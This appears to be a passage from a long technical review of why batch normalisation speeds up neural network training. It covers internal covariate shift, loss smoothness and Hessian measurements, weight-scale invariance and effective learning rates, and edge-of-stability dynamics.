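Every layer after the first learns from the outputs of the layers before it, and those outputs change whenever the earlier layers update their weights. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change in the distribution of a network's features *internal covariate shift* and argued that it slows training because later layers have to keep readjusting.

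They were especially concerned about the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that is nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 but only about 0.007 at an input of 5. If updates to earlier layers push a unit's inputs towards the flat ends, almost no gradient passes through the unit to the layers below it, which slows their learning.

Their direct evidence came from a small sigmoid network trained on MNIST. They tracked the inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer, and the distribution was much steadier with BN. BN also raised test accuracy. On ImageNet, a sigmoid version of their large classifier reached 69.8% accuracy with BN and never beat chance without it. Neither experiment separates the effect of steadier inputs from the effects of everything else that BN changes.

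### Noise after every BN layer

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, made that separation by keeping BN and making the layer inputs unsteady. They trained VGG-style networks on CIFAR-10. At every step they drew a random shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a random scale between 1 and 1.25 for each normalised unit, varied both slightly from example to example, and applied them to the unit's output. Since BN had given the unit a standard deviation of about 1, the shift could move its mean by up to about half a standard deviation, and the amount changed at every step.

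The noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary BN and much faster than the one without BN, even though its distributions were less steady than those of the network without BN. When the researchers added the same noise to the network without BN, it did not train at all.

They also tried dividing by other measures of a feature's size, such as its average absolute value, instead of the standard deviation. These variants trained about as well as BN, although the distributions shifted more than in a network with no normalisation.

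Steady inputs are therefore not necessary for fast training, but the noise experiment is consistent with a weaker version of the original idea. A shift that affects the whole batch changes the mean of the next layer's inputs, and the next BN layer subtracts that mean. This keeps disturbances from building up from layer to layer as they can without BN, which may be why the same noise made training fail without BN.

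### The shift as a change in the gradient

Santurkar and colleagues then defined the shift in a way more closely related to optimisation. For layer $i$, they computed the gradient $g_i$ before an update and the gradient $g_i'$ after all the earlier layers had taken their step. If the earlier layers disturb layer $i$, the two gradients should differ. They tested the VGG network and a 25-layer linear network trained on the full dataset at each step, which removes the effects of mini-batch noise and activation functions.

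BN did not reduce how much a layer's gradient changed after updates to the earlier layers. In the linear network without BN, the gradient hardly changed. Adding BN made the gradients before and after the updates almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained much better.

This measurement also reveals something about the Hessian. For a small gradient step,

$$g_i' - g_i \approx -\eta \sum_{j<i} H_{ij}\, g_j,$$

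where $H_{ij}$ is the block of the Hessian that contains the second derivatives between the weights of layers $i$ and $j$. The change in the gradient is thus a measure of the curvature that links different layers. By this measure, BN left the cross-layer curvature about as large as before in one network and made it larger in the other.

### Loss and gradient along the update direction

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that BN smooths the loss. A function is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than $\beta$ times the distance moved. For a quadratic bowl, the smallest such $\beta$ is the sharpness.

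They tested this by moving along the gradient at each training step of the VGG network, by distances from half the usual step to four times it. At each distance they recorded the loss and how far the gradient had changed, then returned to the original weights and continued training. Without BN, the loss varied widely along this line, especially early in training. The gradient changed by close to 100 times as much as with BN. The "effective" $\beta$, the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance along the line, was consistently lower with BN.

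These quantities bear directly on training, because the optimiser moves along the gradient. They differ from sharpness, though. On a quadratic, the effective $\beta$ along the gradient $g$ is

$$\frac{\|Hg\|}{\|g\|} = \sqrt{\sum_i s_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the gradient's squared length along eigenvector $i$. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. If 99% of the gradient's energy lies along the steep direction, the effective $\beta$ is 99.5. If only 10% does, it is about 32, although the Hessian is the same. Ghorbani and colleagues found that BN spreads the gradient over more directions, so it could lower this measure without flattening the loss at all.

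Santurkar and colleagues measured the distance between two gradients, which also depends on the gradients' lengths. Two short gradients are close together even if they point in completely different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues objected that the analysis "varies wildly with scale", since rescaling the weights of a normalised layer changes the length of its gradient but not the network's output.

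### A theorem about one layer

Santurkar and colleagues support the measurements with a calculation. Add one BN layer after a fully connected layer, keep all the weights the same, and treat the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift as constants. For one unit and a batch of $m$ examples, let $r_j$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output for example $j$, without BN. Let $a$ be the list of these slopes after BN is added. Then

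$$\|a\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|r\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_j r_j \hat x_j\Big)^2\right).$$

Here $\hat x_j$ is the normalised value and $\sigma$ is the batch's standard deviation. The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift or rescale the whole batch, which BN cancels. For the earlier batch of 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a slope of 1 for the first example and 0 for the others, the bracket is $1 - 0.25 - 0.45 = 0.30$. If $\gamma = \sigma$, BN cuts the squared length of the gradient by 70%.

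The proof assumes that the loss has the same gradient with respect to the BN layer's output as with respect to the original output. This is guaranteed when the learned scale and shift restore the original values, in which case $\gamma = \sigma$. Otherwise the later layers receive different inputs, so the gradient can change.

The theorem on smoothness concerns the curvature along $a$. Let $H_y$ and $\hat H_y$ be the matrices of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the unit's outputs, without and with BN. Then

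$$a^\top \hat H_y\, a \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\, a^\top H_y\, a \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{m\sigma^2}\Big(\sum_j r_j \hat x_j\Big)\|a\|^2.$$

BN lowers the curvature along the gradient if $\gamma$ is no larger than $\sigma$, the curvature $a^\top H_y a$ is not negative and the sum $\sum_j r_j \hat x_j$ is positive. Santurkar and colleagues consider the last two conditions mild and argue that the sum is positive as long as the downhill direction leads towards the minimum. But in the four-example batch the sum is −1.34, so the last term raises the bound instead of lowering it.

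The more important limit is that the result covers one layer at a time. Both Ghorbani and colleagues and Yao and colleagues point out that it doesn't describe the curvature of the whole network. Even for that one layer's weights, the bound on the gradient's length is a worst case over all inputs of limited size.

Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each. Without BN, each weight has curvature 1 and the cross-layer curvature is zero, so the sharpness is 1. If BN lowers each weight's own curvature to 0.8 but introduces a cross-layer curvature of 0.7, the sharpness rises to 1.5. The loss as a whole is then sharper even though each layer is smoother by itself. The gradient measurements on the linear network suggest that this can happen, since BN made the layers interact more strongly there.

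### The effect of depth

Santurkar and colleagues had left ResNets out of their study because shortcut connections seem to bring similar benefits to BN. Yao and colleagues studied exactly those networks, and they measured the Hessian of the whole network. They trained ResNets with 20, 32, 38 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, along with versions without BN and versions without shortcuts. For each network they tried five initial learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and kept the best run. The test accuracies were:

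| Layers | Standard ResNet | Without BN | Without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.01% | 87.27% | 90.66% |
| 32 | 92.05% | 66.57% | 89.8% |
| 38 | 92.37% | 53.65% | 88.92% |
| 56 | 93.59% | did not train | 87.38% |

Removing BN hurt accuracy at every depth, but it did not always make the loss sharper. In the ResNet-32, the Hessian trace was about 10,000 without BN and about 2,000 with it. The ResNet-38 also became sharper without BN, but the ResNet-20 had a lower trace and a narrower range of eigenvalues. Yao and colleagues found the same difference between shallow and deep networks on CIFAR-100.

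The ResNet-20 result contradicts the claim that BN always smooths the loss. It also shows that a network with a flatter loss can train worse. Without BN, the network's Hessian eigenvalues stayed clustered around zero until about halfway through the run, but it still finished almost five points behind the version with BN.

The results for deeper networks fit the smoothing claim, but they are harder to interpret. A ResNet-38 with 53.65% accuracy has barely learned the task, and it ended training at a higher loss. Classifiers that make less confident predictions tend to have larger curvature, as in Papyan's linear example, so some of the extra sharpness may result from failed training. Choosing the best learning rate for each network is fair, but the two versions may then have trained at different rates, and the learning rate itself affects curvature.

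Yao and colleagues also removed BN from one part of a network at a time. Their ResNets have three stages, each working at a different image resolution. In the ResNet-56, accuracy fell to 92.20% without BN in the middle stage and to 73.77% without it in the last stage. Removing BN from the last stage also raised that stage's trace fastest. The link between curvature and accuracy holds within a network as well as between networks, although here too the poor fit could be causing the curvature.

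### Curvature before training starts

Measurements at initialisation avoid the problem of failed training because training hasn't started. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of several architectures before the first step, and found that BN raised it in some and lowered it in others.

In a 28-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, BN lowered the initial sharpness, and the version without BN diverged at learning rates above 0.1. In DenseNets, the networks with BN started out sharper than those without it, and some of them diverged at smaller learning rates. But with warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, the DenseNets with BN could train at rates above 0.1 despite their sharper start, while those without BN still could not.

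The arrangement of the layers also matters. Gilmer and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that all contained BN but placed it differently within each block. Networks with the preactivation design, which puts BN and the activation function before the weights, started out sharper and diverged at learning rates above 0.5. Networks with the more common arrangement trained at rates as high as 10.

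*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) had already found that BN can make gradients explode at initialisation. The paper analyses very wide, fully connected networks with random weights and no shortcuts. In these networks, BN makes the gradient grow exponentially as it passes back through the layers. Changing the size of the initial weights or the activation function cannot remove this growth, although keeping the network close to linear reduces it. The paper's simulations confirmed that deep networks of this kind do not train with common initialisations.

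Ioffe and Szegedy had conjectured the opposite, that BN would preserve the size of gradients from layer to layer. They treated each layer as linear and its normalised features as uncorrelated, and left the precise effect for later study.

Santurkar's theorem does not rule out exploding gradients either, because the factor $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ can exceed 1. If the four values in the earlier batch were closer together, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the factor would be 4 and the bound would rise from 0.30 to 1.2, above the original squared length of 1. If each layer lengthened the gradient by just 10%, 50 layers would lengthen it 117-fold. The Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian consists of products of gradients, so exploding gradients should also produce very large curvature in the early layers.

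The theory does not directly explain the DenseNet results, since DenseNets have connections that skip layers. The gradient explosion may also be short-lived. Schoenholz and colleagues found that after a single training step the gradients in different layers were much closer in size, so sharpness at initialisation may be a poor guide to the rest of training.

### The dispute over shortcut connections

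Two-dimensional plots of the loss suggested that shortcut connections make it smoother. Ghorbani and colleagues found the opposite in a ResNet-32, but the Hessian measurements of Yao and colleagues agreed with the plots.

The small eigenvalues in the trace cannot be the whole reason, because Yao and colleagues also found a larger top eigenvalue and a wider spectrum without shortcuts. Depth cannot be the reason either, since both teams used 32 layers and Yao and colleagues saw the same effect at all four depths they tested.

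The two studies measured at different times. Ghorbani and colleagues show the comparison at step 40,000, about the 102nd pass through the data at 128 images per batch. They first cut the learning rate at that same step and found that the large eigenvalues shrink after the cut, so the comparison could depend on which side of the cut each network was on. Yao and colleagues measured at seven points from initialisation to the end of training, and the trace was consistently higher without shortcuts.

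The learning rates may also differ. Ghorbani and colleagues list one schedule for the ResNet-32, starting at 0.1, whereas Yao and colleagues chose the best of five starting rates for each version. If the network without shortcuts did best at a lower rate, that could explain part of its higher curvature.

Label smoothing is another possible cause. Ghorbani and colleagues trained their networks towards slightly uncertain labels, which made the ideal probability for the correct class about 0.91 instead of 1. Yao and colleagues list no smoothing. For cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton term contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.082 at $p = 0.91$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, about 80 times smaller. So without smoothing, a network that fits its training images very closely has much lower curvature than one that fits them slightly less well. If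 shortcuts improve the fit, as He and colleagues found in deeper networks, they would also lower the curvature. With smoothing, networks with and without shortcuts stop at a similar level of confidence, and this difference in curvature mostly disappears.

This would explain why Yao and colleagues saw higher curvature without shortcuts, but not why Ghorbani and colleagues saw lower curvature. The lower curvature may come from differences in weight scale, which neither team describes correcting for in this comparison. Yao and colleagues' evidence is broader, covering several depths, two datasets and all of training. To settle the matter, someone would have to train both versions at the same learning rate, with and without label smoothing, and compare their spectra at equal training loss.

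### Smoothness and the learning rate

Gilmer and colleagues summarise the debate by saying that BN's extra smoothness appears only with higher learning rates. They credit this point to *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020). That paper shows how a high learning rate can lower curvature, but it does not compare networks with and without BN.

Lewkowycz and colleagues used a squared-error loss and measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, whose value at the start of training is $\lambda_0$. At learning rates $\eta$ below $2/\lambda_0$, the curvature stayed almost constant early in training. Above $2/\lambda_0$, the loss first rose, then the curvature fell below $2/\eta$ and training converged. Networks with ReLU trained at rates up to about $12/\lambda_0$ and diverged above that.

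BN could lead to a flatter loss by letting a network train at learning rates that would otherwise make it diverge. The DenseNets fit this account, since those with BN started out sharper but could reach flatter regions with warmup and a high learning rate. So does the small network of Jastrzębski and colleagues, which had a larger top eigenvalue when trained with BN at a low learning rate than without BN at a higher learning rate.

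Batch normalisation (BN) can help even without a higher learning rate. Santurkar and colleagues list a single default learning rate of 0.1 for their VGG runs, and they found more predictable gradients with BN. In Ioffe and Szegedy's ImageNet experiments, the original network took 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy, and adding BN alone cut this to 13.3 million. With a learning rate five times higher, weaker regularisation and a few other changes, the network with BN needed only 2.1 million steps. The original network diverged at that learning rate. The higher rate and the other changes account for a further speedup of about six times, compared with 2.3 times for BN alone.

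The most defensible claim about smoothness is therefore limited to training and does not cover the whole loss surface. In many deep networks, BN makes the gradient a more reliable guide over a long step and allows larger steps without divergence. The evidence does not support the broader claim that BN lowers the Hessian's eigenvalues in every architecture, at every depth and from the first step. Where BN is associated with lower eigenvalues, the comparison is meaningful only if the weights have a comparable scale.

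## Weight scale and the effective learning rate

Networks with batch normalisation (BN) rarely have weights of comparable scale, because BN cancels the effect of any change in the length of a layer's weights. This property, called scale invariance, makes raw Hessian eigenvalues hard to compare. It also underlies another explanation of why BN speeds up training, in which the step size adjusts automatically.

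### Longer weights, smaller eigenvalues

Let $w$ be the weights of a normalised layer, so that $L(cw) = L(w)$ for every $c > 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$, once and then again, gives

$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w), \qquad \nabla^2 L(cw) = \frac{1}{c^2}\,\nabla^2 L(w).$$

Doubling the weights of a batch-normalised layer leaves the network's output unchanged, but it halves the layer's gradient and divides every eigenvalue of its Hessian block by four. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, use a toy loss with two weights, $L = x^2/(x^2+y^2)$, which depends only on the ratio of $x$ to $y$. At the minimum $(0, 1)$, the curvature along $x$ is 2. At $(0, 10)$, where the ratio is the same, it is 0.02.

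Ghorbani and colleagues used the ratio $\zeta$ of two eigenvalues to cancel this factor. Suppose two normalised layers have one large eigenvalue each, 100 and 10, and no curvature links them, so the ratio is 10. Doubling the weights of both layers reduces the eigenvalues to 25 and 2.5 and leaves the ratio at 10. But doubling only the first layer's weights gives 25 and 10, a ratio of 2.5.

Scaling all the normalised weights by the same factor can still change the ratio if some parameters are not scale-invariant, such as those of an output layer without BN. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) shows that the Hessian block of these parameters stays the same when the normalised weights grow. If the eigenvalue of 10 in the example belonged to the output layer, doubling all the normalised weights would again cut the ratio to 2.5.

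### Rescaling without batch normalisation

Networks without BN have a similar problem if they use ReLU. Multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU passes a positive factor straight through. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the Hessian then becomes

$$H' = D H D, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1} I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I \end{pmatrix}.$$

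The two-weight network from the first section, which computes the same function at $(1, 1)$ as at the much sharper point $(10, 0.1)$, is a small example of this. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp. In deeper networks, moving scale between layers can raise most of the nonzero eigenvalues at once, if no layer holds too large a share of the parameters. The pattern of a few outliers above a flat bulk can therefore also depend on how weight scale is divided between layers.

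In the two-weight network, rescaling cannot bring the sharpness of a perfect fit below 2, because $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is smallest when the weights are equal. A normalised layer has no such lower limit, so longer weights can make it look arbitrarily flat.

Dinh and colleagues argued against the idea that flat minima generalise better. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) replies that anyone who rescales the parameters must also rescale the penalty on large weights. The ratio of an eigenvalue to the penalty, which is what matters for generalisation, then stays the same. For training speed, the learning rate plays a similar role to the penalty. The network at $(10, 0.1)$ needs smaller steps than the one at $(1, 1)$, so its high sharpness is a good guide to gradient descent from that point but a poor guide to the function.

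### The effective learning rate

Differentiating $L(cw) = L(w)$ with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives $\nabla L(w)^\top w = 0$. The gradient is always perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem each plain gradient step lengthens them:

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\,\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2.$$

Since only the direction $v = w/\|w\|$ affects the output, the useful question is how far a step turns it. Substituting $\nabla L(w) = \nabla L(v)/\|w\|$ into the update gives

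$$w_{t+1} = \|w_t\|\left(v_t - \frac{\eta}{\|w_t\|^2}\,\nabla L(v_t)\right).$$

The direction of the weights $w$ follows gradient descent on the unit sphere with step size $\eta/\|w\|^2$, the effective learning rate. Multiplying the initial weights by 10 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 100. Arora and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the initial scale along with the learning rate.

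In the toy loss, the gradient at $(1, 1)$ is $(0.5, -0.5)$, and a step with $\eta = 1$ leads to $(0.5, 1.5)$, where the loss is 0.1. From $(10, 10)$, a step with the same learning rate lowers the loss only from 0.5 to 0.495, while a step with $\eta = 100$ leads to $(5, 15)$, where the loss is again 0.1.

Adam removes only part of this dependence. Its steps do not shrink when the gradient does, so its effective rate is $\eta/\|w\|$ instead of $\eta/\|w\|^2$, according to *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017).

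### The balance with weight decay

The effective learning rate keeps falling if nothing limits the growth of the weights. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that it fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data in the first layer of a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant between scheduled learning rate cuts.

Weight decay multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\rho$ at each step, where $\rho$ is a small coefficient. Let $g^2$ be the average squared length of the mini-batch gradient on the unit sphere. The length of the weights stops changing when the shrinkage per step, about $2\eta\rho\|w\|^2$, equals the growth, $\eta^2 g^2/\|w\|^2$. Solving for the length gives

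$$\|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta\, g^2}{2\rho}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\rho}}{g}.$$

At equilibrium, the effective learning rate depends on the product $\eta\rho$, which Li and colleagues call the intrinsic learning rate. (Van Laarhoven's printed formula has $\sqrt{\eta/\rho}$, but his equations lead to $\sqrt{\eta\rho}$.) In van Laarhoven's experiments with a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\rho$, as expected if only the product matters.

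With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.0005$ and $g = 1$, the squared length settles at 10 and the effective rate at 0.01. Cutting $\eta$ to 0.01 immediately lowers the effective rate to 0.001. The weights then shrink until the squared length is about 3.2, and the effective rate climbs back to about 0.003. This takes on the order of $1/(4\eta\rho)$ steps, which is 50,000 here. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) also notes that proving such a balance requires both the length of the weights and the length of the updates to settle.

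Hoffer, Banner and colleagues (2018), in *Norm matters*, tested whether weight decay does anything in a normalised network besides change the effective learning rate. They trained an 11-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, but corrected each channel's learning rate so that its effective rate matched a run with weight decay. Test accuracy was similar to that run's throughout training. It was also similar when they kept the learning rate constant and multiplied the length of the weights by $\sqrt{10}$ in place of each scheduled tenfold cut in the rate. The correction needs the weight lengths from a finished run, so it is not a practical training method.

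The balance can also fail when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. The gradients nearly vanish, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so curvature grows as $1/\|w\|^2$. Li and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet variant on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent and weight decay. It easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there, and its loss swung between almost zero and high values. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) links such loss spikes to the same shrinkage, which in its experiments was much faster in scale-invariant layers than in an output layer without normalisation.

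### Automatic rate tuning

Weight growth suggests a different reason why BN helps. If the learning rate is too high, the first steps make the weights much longer, which lowers the effective rate until training is stable. This happens on the toy loss when gradient descent starts from $(1, 1)$ without weight decay. The loss's curvature on the unit circle is at most 2, so the effective rate should be below 1.

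| Learning rate | Effective rate at the start | Effective rate after one step | Steps until the loss is below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | about 460 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | about 115 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | about 11,500 |

On a quadratic bowl with the same curvature, a learning rate of 100 would make the error diverge. Here a single step takes the weights to $(-49, 51)$, and the run then converges. But the longer weights reduce the effective learning rate too far, and the higher the initial rate, the slower the rest of the run. Nor can this mechanism raise a rate that starts too low, because without weight decay the weights never get shorter.

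Arora and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the learning rate for the other parameters is well chosen, full-batch gradient descent approaches a point with zero gradient for any fixed positive learning rate on the scale-invariant weights. After $T$ steps, the smallest gradient so far is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which matches the best known guarantee for gradient descent with a tuned learning rate. For SGD, it is of order $T^{-1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors, which also matches the guarantee with tuning. They measure the gradient at unit-length weights, because longer weights alone would make it smaller.

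The theorem comes with several conditions:

- The loss must be smooth, which excludes ReLU.
- BN's small safety constant $\varepsilon$ must scale with the weights, because a fixed one breaks the invariance.
- Someone still has to tune the rate for the parameters that are not scale-invariant.
- The smoothness constants can grow exponentially with depth, and Arora and colleagues call the application to deep networks "rather conceptual".

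A point with zero gradient need not be a minimum. The bound contains a term proportional to the square of the learning rate, so the bound is thousands of times weaker at a rate of 100 than at 1. The theorem explains why networks with BN tolerate badly chosen learning rates, but it does not show that they train faster than well-tuned networks without BN, which it does not cover.

In practice, though, this automatic tuning may explain much of BN's benefit, since people usually try only a few learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy's network diverged at five times its normal learning rate without BN but trained well at that rate with it. Automatic tuning might also explain why Ghorbani and colleagues had to cut the learning rate a hundredfold when BN used full-dataset statistics. If those statistics lag behind the weights, doubling the weights briefly doubles the output, so the network temporarily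 loses its invariance to weight scale and the protection that invariance provides. Nobody has tested this explanation.

In a normalised layer, the nominal learning rate is a poor guide to how far a step turns the weights. This complicates the previous section's point that BN speeds up training even at an unchanged learning rate. Two networks trained at a learning rate of 0.1 may take steps of very different effective size, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the loss's shape from the effect of step size.

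### Sharpness on the unit sphere

One way to remove the scale from a curvature measure is to rescale the weights to length 1 before computing the Hessian. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, call the top eigenvalue there the spherical sharpness. By the $1/c^2$ law, it equals $\|w\|^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the ordinary sharpness, so

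$$\eta\,\lambda_1 = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2} \times \text{spherical sharpness}.$$

Ordinary sharpness and spherical sharpness can move in opposite directions. For full-batch gradient descent with weight decay, Lyu and colleagues show that once the network is close to a minimum, the weights shrink and ordinary sharpness rises until it reaches the stability threshold, $2/\eta$. The weights then oscillate along the steepest direction, which slowly pushes them towards solutions with lower spherical sharpness. The proof assumes a small learning rate, a smooth loss, a single largest eigenvalue and scale invariance in every parameter.

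An 11-layer VGG, modified slightly to be smooth and fully scale-invariant, fitted every CIFAR-10 training image after about 680 steps. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, the spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, after which test accuracy reached 84.3%. Without weight decay, the spherical sharpness stopped changing once the loss was small, and test accuracy stayed at 66.4%.

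These results come from full-batch training and concern generalisation more than speed, but they show that a rising $\lambda_1$ in a normalised network may reflect shorter weights rather than a sharper function. Spherical sharpness cannot show whether BN makes a loss flatter, because it is undefined for networks without normalisation.

### Comparing networks with and without BN

*Position* (2025) proves that a normalised network trained with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has an exact counterpart trained with an exponentially growing learning rate. The two networks compute the same function at every step, though the weights of one can have a far larger norm. This gives a strict test for any measure of a normalised network, which should have the same value for both. A raw Hessian eigenvalue fails this test because it depends on the weight norm.

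Several earlier comparisons depend on raw eigenvalues. In Yao and colleagues' ResNet-32, the Hessian trace was about five times as large without BN as with it. If most of the trace with BN comes from normalised layers, dividing their weights by about 2.2 would close the gap. The widths of the spectra in *Is Batch Norm unique?* also depend on the initial weight scale, not only on the normaliser.

The gradient covariance has the same problem, because its top eigenvalue, which Jastrzębski and colleagues found to be larger with BN, also scales as $1/c^2$. Their ratio of smallest to largest eigenvalue does not change if all the weights are rescaled by the same factor, but it can change otherwise. The "effective" $\beta$ of Santurkar and colleagues falls to a quarter when the weights double. Cohen and colleagues found that this $\beta$ settled near $2/\eta$ in full-batch training, both with and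 without BN.

Some results hold despite the weight-scale problem. Granziol changed the BN statistics without changing the weights, so weight scale cannot explain the drop he saw within one network. Gilmer and colleagues used the initial sharpness to predict which learning rates would make training diverge, and the raw sharpness at the actual weights is the relevant measure for that. Ghorbani and colleagues checked that the weights in their mini-batch and full-dataset networks were of similar overall size, though individual layers could still have differed.

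A fair comparison depends on the question being asked. To compare how curved the functions are, one can rescale each normalised weight vector to length 1, which multiplies the Hessian block linking vectors $i$ and $j$ by $\|w_i\|\|w_j\|$ and needs no extra Hessian-vector products. Very large gradient components discouraged Ghorbani and colleagues from using a normalisation of this kind, but such components are to be expected for long weight vectors, because the rescaling multiplies their gradients by their length.

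The spectrum of $\eta H$ is better for judging how well gradient descent will do from the current weights. If all the weights are scale-invariant, multiplying them by $c$ and the learning rate by $c^2$ changes neither this spectrum nor the path of the weight directions. The spectrum is also defined for networks without BN. To compare networks, one would tune the learning rate for each separately, then compare the values of $\eta\lambda_i$ at equal training loss. When one layer's weights grow, that layer starts to learn more slowly than the others, so in this setting the resulting change in $\zeta$ reflects a real effect rather than an error.

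A further control would hold the length of the normalised weights constant during training to switch off the automatic tuning. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) describes such experiments by Kodryan and colleagues, in which training converged, hovered in a chaotic equilibrium or diverged, depending on the effective learning rate. Normalised networks can therefore diverge when their weights cannot grow. If BN kept its advantage over a tuned network without BN under this restriction, the self-adjusting step size could not fully explain that advantage.

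## How the learning rate sets the largest eigenvalue

The largest value of $\eta\lambda_i$ does little to distinguish networks trained with full-batch gradient descent. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks this way, it settled at about 2 in almost every one, because the largest eigenvalue rose until it reached the stability threshold, $2/\eta$, and then stayed there. The learning rate they picked therefore determined the largest eigenvalue, whereas on a quadratic the curvature limits the learning rate.

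### Sharpness rises to the threshold

In their basic experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a squared-error loss. At a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose almost the whole time, but it stayed below the threshold of 600 until the network reached 99% training accuracy. They named this steady rise progressive sharpening.

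At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic. For about 215 steps the oscillation was too small to affect the loss much, and then the loss spiked. On a quadratic, training would have diverged, but here the sharpness stopped rising and hovered just above 200 while the loss kept falling unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability.

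Before the sharpness reached the threshold, the learning rate affected only how fast this network moved along its path. Runs with different rates had the same sharpness when the number of steps times $\eta$ was the same. They all followed the gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. Each run left that path when the sharpness reached its own threshold, which was 100 for a run at 0.02 and 200 for a run at 0.01.

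Cohen and colleagues then trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness settled at 200, and lowered the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. The same happened in a convolutional ReLU network and with a cross-entropy loss. The larger steps had kept the network out of sharper regions that were already available.

The pattern held for eleven small architectures with both losses, a two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, a 20-layer linear network, and three standard classifiers on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. For the classifiers, they compared ordinary large steps with the gradient flow:

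| Network | Sharpness at the start | Sharpness reached on the gradient flow | Steps needed if the rate is always stable | Steps taken at a large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 with BN | 6.4 | 2,228 (99% accuracy) | 16,622 | 329 ($\eta = 0.16$) |
| VGG-11 without BN | 0.64 | 2,462 (37% accuracy) | 9,876 | 355 ($\eta = 0.16$) |
| ResNet-32 with BN | 1.07 | 761 (43% accuracy) | 26,923 | 99 ($\eta = 2$) |

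Each row gives the step counts for reaching the accuracy in brackets. A learning rate low enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout would have made training about 28 to 270 times slower.

A common rule sets the learning rate at each step to $1/\lambda_1$, the best value for the steepest direction of a quadratic. Cohen and colleagues tried it, recomputing the sharpness $\lambda_1$ during training, and it did much worse than a constant rate of one over the initial sharpness. The rule lowers the rate as the sharpness rises, whereas the constant rate stops the sharpness from rising so far.

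Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With a cross-entropy loss, it usually falls near the end of training. In some ReLU networks, it levels off slightly below $2/\eta$. Nobody has yet explained why progressive sharpening happens.

### Batch-normalised networks reach the same threshold

Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiments on three convolutional networks with BN. The sharpness again rose to $2/\eta$, except at very small learning rates, where it levelled off a little below this threshold at the weights themselves. Even then, its maximum along the line between successive weights reached $2/\eta$. They measured the sharpness at eight points on each line, and do not know why BN makes it necessary to look between the weights.

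In full-batch training, then, BN did not lower the sharpness along the path. Cohen and colleagues used this to dispute the claim of Santurkar and colleagues that BN lowers the "effective" $\beta$ along the update. In Santurkar and colleagues' own plot for a VGG network trained at a learning rate of 0.1, that quantity stays around 20, which is $2/0.1$, both with and without BN, though the curve is more regular with BN.

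Santurkar and colleagues had also found a much lower effective $\beta$ with BN in a deep linear network, but they had measured it over a distance 30 times longer than the actual training step. When Cohen and colleagues measured it over one training step, it was close to $2/\eta$ with and without BN. Over the longer distance, they too found that it stayed near $2/\eta$ with BN and was much larger without it. The BN network's gradient therefore stays predictable well beyond the current step, which may be why BN allows larger steps.

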